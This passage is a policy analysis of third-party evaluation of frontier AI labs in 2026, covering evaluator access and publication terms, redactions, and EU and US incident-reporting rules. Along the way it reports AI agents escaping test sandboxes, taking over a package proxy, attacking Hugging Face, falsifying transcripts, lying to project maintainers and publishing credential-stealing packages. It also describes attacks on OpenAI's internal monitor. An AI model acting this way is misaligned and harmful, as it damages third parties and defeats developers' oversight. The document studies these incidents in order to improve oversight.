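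Anthropic is building three tiers of access for its evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less access than METR but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic could therefore block an unfavourable review on one of the most dangerous subjects, although it says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

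Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people would struggle just to read what Anthropic produces (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Adding evaluators would be easier than making them as independent as bank examiners. A bank can neither choose nor dismiss its examiners, but Anthropic invited METR.

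### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It said assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Each organisation's job is much narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions:

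- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI find and correct problems during training, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

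OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that for such a survey, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

The restrictions on interviews are the most worrying part of Apollo's terms. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI has to be involved before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who approached the assessors with bad news about OpenAI therefore couldn't discuss it until the company knew about the conversation.

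Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its findings. This rule is easier to defend because it keeps rumours out of a report without letting OpenAI hide its refusal.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That fairly describes a pilot, but Altman promised more than that in September.

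As thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The summer's events make this a serious omission, because an assessor who studied only the models would have missed OpenAI's decision to resume hacking tests after agents had taken over its package proxy.

Evaluators can still find faults through narrow projects. In October METR reported that one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities (METR's *Updates*). OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader test of monitoring but have not settled its scope.

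### The terms compared

A dash means that the parties do not appear to have announced a term.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk staff; three excluded categories | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | METR: records and saved versions from one training run. Transluce: selected models and alignment tests. Goodfire: models' internal workings |
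| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion | METR: misbehaviour in that run. Transluce: quality of alignment tests. Goodfire: problems in training |
| Length | — | Four months | Transluce: six weeks, perhaps eight more in 2027. Others: — |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | — | METR: none, but free use of models. Others: — |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports | Transluce: nothing about internal-only models. Goodfire: some findings |
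| Redaction | Narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information |
| Delay | — | OpenAI may request it | OpenAI may request it |
| Termination | — | — | — |

*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI's November post, gives the company the right to request publication delays. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if OpenAI released a model before a critical report about it was published. Evaluators should ask for a fixed limit on the length of delays, with an exception only for a security flaw that OpenAI has not yet repaired.

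The gap in the last row is the most important, because a developer that can end an arrangement whenever it likes has a good substitute for a veto. A contract could reduce this power by requiring the developer to explain publicly why it ended the arrangement and by letting the evaluator publish what it had found so far.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's November report

From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The project was separate from the embedded team, and its looser redaction rules let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's statement about this appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

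METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express reports that METR estimated benchmark scores were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also wrote that it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, says that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers who doubt METR's conclusion about them cannot check its reasoning for errors.

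METR accepts that the report does not make its evidence transparent. Much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considers ideal. As a partial remedy, METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

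Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the acceleration are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers a "roadmap" and so increase the risk that concerns METR.

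McCandlish's argument about risk is strong, because details of how to speed up AI research would help every competitor, including careless ones. The argument is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same redactions protect its business and outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing material is dangerous and how much is only commercially valuable.

The redactions do not seem to have hidden an embarrassing conclusion. METR said in a separate review that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic did not stop Ajeya Cotra of METR from writing publicly that, from her reading, the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

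Earlier redactions had done less damage. In March METR (2026) reviewed five redactions connected with Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It concluded that disclosure would have harmed Anthropic somewhat in each case without greatly improving public understanding, though it had a reservation about one. METR also had few concerns about OpenAI's cuts to the Hugging Face report. Those reports concerned how models behave, which an evaluator can often describe without revealing how the developer built them. A report on why research is speeding up has to use the developer's secrets as evidence.

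The narrower rules for the embedded team might therefore change little if METR studied the same question again. Anthropic has said that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. If those details form one of the predefined categories, Anthropic could again remove much the same material. METR could complain publicly, but readers would still have to decide whether to believe METR or Anthropic.

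A second evaluator could read the full report in confidence and publish a short statement on whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions and whether each redaction fits its category. McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard already uses a similar method for dangerous details in biology. More people would learn Anthropic's secrets, but the public would no longer depend on one organisation's judgement.

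### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October).

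The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. Balesni has since said that during the week of the dismissals, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised much more.

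The public evidence does not show which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule while doing a legitimate job, especially if the rule was unclear. In any case, other employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator, as the three warned in a letter.

Clear permission would help more than a general promise not to retaliate. Anthropic's staff may share anything with METR's team except information in the excluded categories, so they can tell beforehand what is safe to say. OpenAI's approved lists put more of the burden on employees, who may not know whether a conversation needs permission.

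### Security checks and the power to exclude critics

Developers need to check their evaluators' security. Earlier this year attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an embedded evaluator holds secrets that would attract more capable attackers. An evaluator that runs hacking tests also needs a secure sandbox.

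However, a developer that decides which evaluators are secure enough can also turn away one it dislikes, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether security was the real reason. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, OpenAI in many cases approves each member of an assessor's team. Anthropic's four conditions for evaluators are expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. Expertise is a reasonable requirement, but a company can easily doubt the expertise of a critic.

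Excluding evaluators can bias results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose four evaluators differ only in strictness, which is normally distributed. If the developer knows their reputations and excludes the strictest, the average verdict of the other three will be about a third of a standard deviation milder than the average of all four. If it always hires the most lenient, the verdict will be about one standard deviation milder.

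Evaluators may also soften their work to avoid being excluded. METR admitted that such concerns somewhat influenced its Hugging Face report, but other evaluators might be less candid.

A developer could keep the security check but have less discretion over who passes it. It could publish its requirements, have an independent security auditor judge whether an evaluator meets them, and give written reasons for rejecting any evaluator that does. The evaluator could publish those reasons with sensitive details removed. The developer would still decide what its systems can safely expose, but it could not reject a critic for a security weakness that the auditor had not found.

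### Developer control, common standards and neutral funding

Supporters of developer control can point out that the company knows best which details are dangerous and suffers most directly from a leak. OpenAI also argues that different evaluations need different access. As long as embedded evaluation remains largely voluntary, a company that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part, so modest access may be better than none.

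These are good reasons to let developers protect particular secrets, but not to let them choose which employees an evaluator interviews or decide whether the public learns that they refused a request. The need for voluntary cooperation is also a weaker argument than it looks, because companies under investigation and in court can benefit from a credible outside report.

Common standards would strengthen the evaluators' position. Each now negotiates alone, and a developer can favour whoever accepts the least access. METR has published its own terms, and the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter sets minimum conditions for embedded work. If the main evaluators all refused to work without private interviews and a right to explain redactions, a developer would find it harder to replace one with another.

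A standard could also lock in weak terms too early, or favour the evaluators that wrote it over newcomers. The answer is to standardise the few conditions that matter in almost every project: interviews, publication, delay and termination. Technical access could vary with the question. Goodfire needs access to a model's internals, while someone checking whether OpenAI follows its own rules needs emails and meeting notes.

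METR relies on donations, so money is a smaller problem for it than access to unreleased models, which no donor can provide. In August it reported commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months. Its donors include foundations and the UK AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office (METR). The free use of OpenAI's models during the Hugging Face review was worth less than 1 per cent of those commitments.

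Few evaluators can raise that much in donations. A neutral body could collect money from developers in proportion to their size and pay evaluators from a common fund. Evaluators would then lose no income by criticising a developer. Their staff could be as expert as a paid contractor's, and smaller organisations could afford to do work that only METR can now do unpaid.

The fund's managers could favour the companies that finance it, or choose poor evaluators because they understand the subject less well than developers do. Publishing their decisions and keeping developers off the board would reduce the risk of favouritism, and technical advisers would help the managers choose better evaluators. These measures would not remove every conflict of interest. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.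 Goodfire's refusal is reassuring, but a possible sale of that size could influence an evaluator far more than a fee, so evaluators should have to disclose such offers.

If a fund only paid evaluators, developers would still choose them. The fund would make evaluators much more independent if it also assigned them, with developers able to object on stated security grounds. Developers are unlikely to accept such an arrangement voluntarily.

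### Whether companies act on the findings

An independent and well-funded evaluation achieves little if the developer ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November, looked for public evidence of how companies had responded to evaluations. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them.

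Most of those findings did not call for a response. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' stricter criteria for significant risk.

A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the finding.

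| Question | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant findings with a documented company response | 25 of 179 | 14 per cent |
| Significant findings without one | 154 of 179 | 86 per cent |
| Adverse findings that policymakers took up | 40 of 211 | 19 per cent |
| Adverse findings that led to binding action | 1 of 211 | Under 1 per cent |

A company that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, counts as not having responded. Companies therefore did not necessarily ignore the 86 per cent of serious findings recorded as having no response. If they had quietly fixed half of these 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57 per cent. The Belfer Center researchers limit their conclusion to the public evidence for this reason.

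That evidence is still poor, but companies could easily improve it by disclosing when they act on a finding and crediting the testers. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it redesigned its safeguards after the American and British institutes had defeated them. A developer loses little by such disclosure, except perhaps when the flaw is not yet fully fixed.

The study covers the period before the embedded arrangements. These arrangements could make companies more responsive but the public evidence worse. If Goodfire finds a fault during training, OpenAI's researchers may correct it within days without anyone outside hearing of it. Transluce cannot publish its results on internal-only models. A later study using the same method might therefore miss some of the most useful work.

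Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. An embedded agreement could include a simple version, requiring the developer to answer each serious finding in writing within, say, 30 days, stating what it had changed or why it had changed nothing. The evaluator would then test any fix and publish the result, or at least the number of unresolved findings.

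## Public rules for evaluators, audits and incident reports, as of December 2026

Outside testing at Anthropic and OpenAI depends on the developers' consent. Public rules could make it compulsory, but few did by early December 2026. The main binding duties are to report incidents, and they fall on developers. Irregular, for example, would not have had to report anything under the EU, California or New York rules.

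In this table, a dash means that the rule or commitment does not appear to settle the question.

| Rule or commitment | Status | Must an outsider test the model? | Who decides that the outsider is qualified? | Must anyone report a failure during testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | No | The Commission, for experts it appoints itself | The developer, "without undue delay", if it is a "serious incident" |
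| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Usually | The developer, using the Code's criteria | The developer, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | No | — | The developer, within 15 days, if it is a "critical safety incident" |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | No | — | The developer, within 72 hours, for the same kinds of incident |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for developers | No, but the government may test | — | No |
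| White House accord | Voluntary | An outsider assesses safety practices | — | — |
| California's November proposals | Not yet law | Yes | The state, through licences | The developer, within 48 hours |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | "Where appropriate" | — | Shared alerts, with no deadline |

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must secure these models, report serious incidents and run tests that include simulated attacks. They can do all the testing themselves, but the European Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

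Developers can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the act. Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or the developer searches early and finds nobody suitable. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because evaluators are scarce, developers may need this second exception often.

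Under the Code, a qualified evaluator has expertise in the risk, experience testing models and suitable information security, and agrees to protect confidential information. The developer decides whether an evaluator meets these criteria. The criteria protect the developer's secrets but do not require an evaluator to prove that its sandbox is closed. The Code's security commitments also aim to stop people, or the model itself, from taking the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

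Signatories also promise to give some independent evaluators free access to models after release, and not to retaliate against those who follow the rules. These promises meet part of what Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024.

The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, by up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, so it has to show its compliance some other way.

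### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and imposes further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The larger developers must publish a safety framework and state how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, though they may lawfully report no involvement. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to reduce opposition, a California Assembly analysis shows.

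The state has since begun to build a voluntary audit system. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors (CIO Dive). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets a deadline of 1 May 2027 for the criteria that verifiers must meet. The deadline for the registry is 1 December 2027.

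Auditors who enrol must describe their procedures and list any accreditations they hold, according to the bill text in ETO AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. That would help customers compare auditors, but a list of accreditations doesn't prove competence. The 2025 version required enrolment only for audits that another state law requires, according to a California Senate analysis. If that limit survived, the registry will have little effect on the largest developers until legislators pass a law requiring audits.

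On 16 November, Newsom's administration proposed requiring developers to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences. It might also assign them to developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Verifiers would give regulators unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Under that rule, a regulator could have checked the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November report. The proposal needs legislation, and legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December.

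New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has a shorter reporting deadline than SB 53, but neither law requires an outside test.

### Federal commitments and bills

President Trump's June order lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The White House decided not to publish the resulting framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the tests are.

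On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They pledged to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices, NPR reports. An auditor could assess those practices by reading policies and interviewing staff, without testing a model. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). According to the commitment's text, it "may make sense to codify" the recommendations later (Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

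In December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could apparently meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 31 December with an auditor of its own choice.

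Congress has several proposals but no agreement. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the bill would turn independent verification into a profession, which could give insurers a basis for pricing AI risks. Another proposal, GAAIA, would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous deployment. OpenAI's own blueprint gives the government only an advisory role (Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*).

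Anthropic had been circulating a bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October). The draft seems narrower than Anthropic's policy framework, which, according to Fathom, would let the government block or deter the release of any model that outside assessment found unacceptably risky.

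### The Paris Call and British plans

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November). Shared alerts would have been useful in July, when Irregular's customers learned of the same fault at different times, but two of the four developers whose models caused incidents in Irregular's tests did not sign.

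Britain has a leading government evaluator, AISI, but no law requiring developers to submit models to it. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and incident disclosure during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November). Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill. If they do, AISI will keep relying on developers to submit models voluntarily for some time.

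### Whether developers had to report the summer's incidents

OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It may not have had to, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
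- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems in use and did not adapt it when they added rules for models. Harm to property is the only part of it that could plausibly cover the Hugging Face attack, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

The Commission's guidelines fill the gap by adding "serious cybersecurity breaches", such as cyberattacks and a model's theft of its own weights. A model that steals its own weights is the attacker, so LawAI infers that the term covers attacks by models as well as attacks on them. The inference is convincing because the Code lists cyber offences by models among the risks that developers must address, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court.

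The act may also not cover a model that is still being tested. Anselm Küsters of the think tank CEP points out in *Reward Hacking Was Not the Whole Story* that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the persistent model that did most of the damage. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released it on 9 July, two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brings the incident under the act, and that OpenAI therefore had to report on every model that played a significant part.

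That argument would not work for Anthropic's internal research model, which compromised a company's application in a separate run that involved no released model. On a narrow reading of the act, Anthropic could have withheld that case from the AI Office.

OpenAI's filings show how much leeway the uncertainty leaves. The company did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of Ruby code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It reported its agents' takeover of a German-language wiki in the spring. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that report but would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay".

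#### The gaps in the state laws

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the definition may miss the Hugging Face attack. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury or damage of more than $1 billion. The fourth requires all of these:

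- The model used deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.
- It demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

In July, Arnold and Llerena did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR has since found that some falsified their transcripts, which makes deception easier to show. The test was designed to measure hacking, so the second condition is arguably met too. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because nobody was injured and the known financial damage was limited. It also requires the developer to judge the wider meaning of an incident before anyone has investigated it.

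The other summer cases fit even less well. Claude's break-ins during Irregular's tests injured nobody, and nothing published suggests that it deceived Anthropic to carry them out. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 lied to the maintainers of a GitHub project, but the definition covers only deception of the developer. Kimi K3's invalid benchmark result would not count under any of these rules, even if somebody had relied on it when deciding to release a model.

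SB 53 also covers only incidents involving models trained with more than 10^26 operations. LawAI says public data does not show whether OpenAI's persistent model passed that threshold. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could increasingly fall below the threshold.

#### Deadlines and the content of reports

Suppose each rule had covered the Hugging Face attack and the deadline ran from 20 July, when OpenAI discovered its connection to the breach.

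| Rule | Time allowed | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| California's proposal | 48 hours | 22 July |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days | 25 July |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 4 August |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these dates, but its first account left out the agents' takeover of the package proxy earlier that month. An SB 53 report would not have had to include the takeover either, because it needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. The law gives the state's emergency office no specific power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. The EU Code is stronger here because it requires updates and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

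These deadlines also don't start until the developer learns of the incident. If an evaluator notices nothing for six months, or is slow to pass on a warning, the developer can still report on time. Public reporting therefore depends partly on the notification clauses in private contracts.

LawAI recommends that California require developers to report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, or any circumvention of its developer's controls, even if no harm results. Developers would also have to report near misses, preserve evidence for five years and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they couldn't avoid reporting by not looking for incidents. The state could compel disclosure of records and send confidential alerts to other developers exposed to the same weakness. Such alerts would be useful for a shared fault like Irregular's.

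Wider reporting duties could overwhelm a small state office with minor reports, or take staff away from containing an attack. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report once the incident is over. Reporting would also be easier if it did not risk punishment. The Code already provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and LawAI suggests going further with a safe harbor like the one in aviation.

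### Licensing, private accreditation or neither

California's proposed licences would give evaluators some protection from the developers they assess. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies (CalMatters). Having the state assign auditors would ease that pressure. A licence could also make the connection test in Anthropic's August practices a legal duty and add a duty to report every escape.

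A licence based only on expertise would not have prevented the summer's incidents, because Irregular would probably have qualified. Revoking a licence would also be difficult when several developers depend on the same evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) notes that few outside assessors exist, and strict entry requirements could keep new ones out.

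The political risk is greater at the federal level. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials have been sceptical of the best-qualified evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, called outside assessments "pseudoscience". An administration with the power to license evaluators could exclude METR for its opinions.

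Private accreditation would make that harder, and a private body could update its requirements faster than a legislature could. Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test models before release, modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator (Rubio-Licht). But US brokers generally have to join FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. A voluntary AI body would have neither compulsory membership nor government supervision, and it would probably depend on the developers for money.

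Fathom, an advocacy group, proposes a mixed system in which licensed organisations compete for the business of developers, who opt in to gain trust and "legal clarity". Competition could bring in more evaluators, but it could also reward lenient ones unless the licensing authority compares their results and acts on suspicious differences.

Anthropic's draft bill would spare evaluators the cost of a licence. This suits exploratory research, where a newcomer may have the best idea, but it is a poor basis for an audit mandate. If the law requires an audit but sets no test of competence or independence, a developer can comply by hiring the most lenient evaluator it can find.

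A mandate can fail because of its scope, whichever option legislators choose. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change much. Employers could largely decide whether the law covered their tool. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18.

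A mandate to test frontier models could likewise be too narrow if it ignored how developers run their own tests. The warning about protecting companies also applies to Fathom's "legal clarity". If that meant protection from lawsuits, a company whose database a model had deleted might lose its claim because a verifier had approved the developer's practices.

A licence would be most useful for running hacking tests with reduced safeguards. An inspector can check whether a sandbox is closed, whether a monitor stops a run and whether somebody is on duty without judging the evaluator's views on AI, so there is less room to exclude evaluators for political reasons. Private accreditation could cover competence in other kinds of test. Developers and government institutes would need the same licence for their own hacking tests, since OpenAI's and AISI's environments failed, not just Irregular's.
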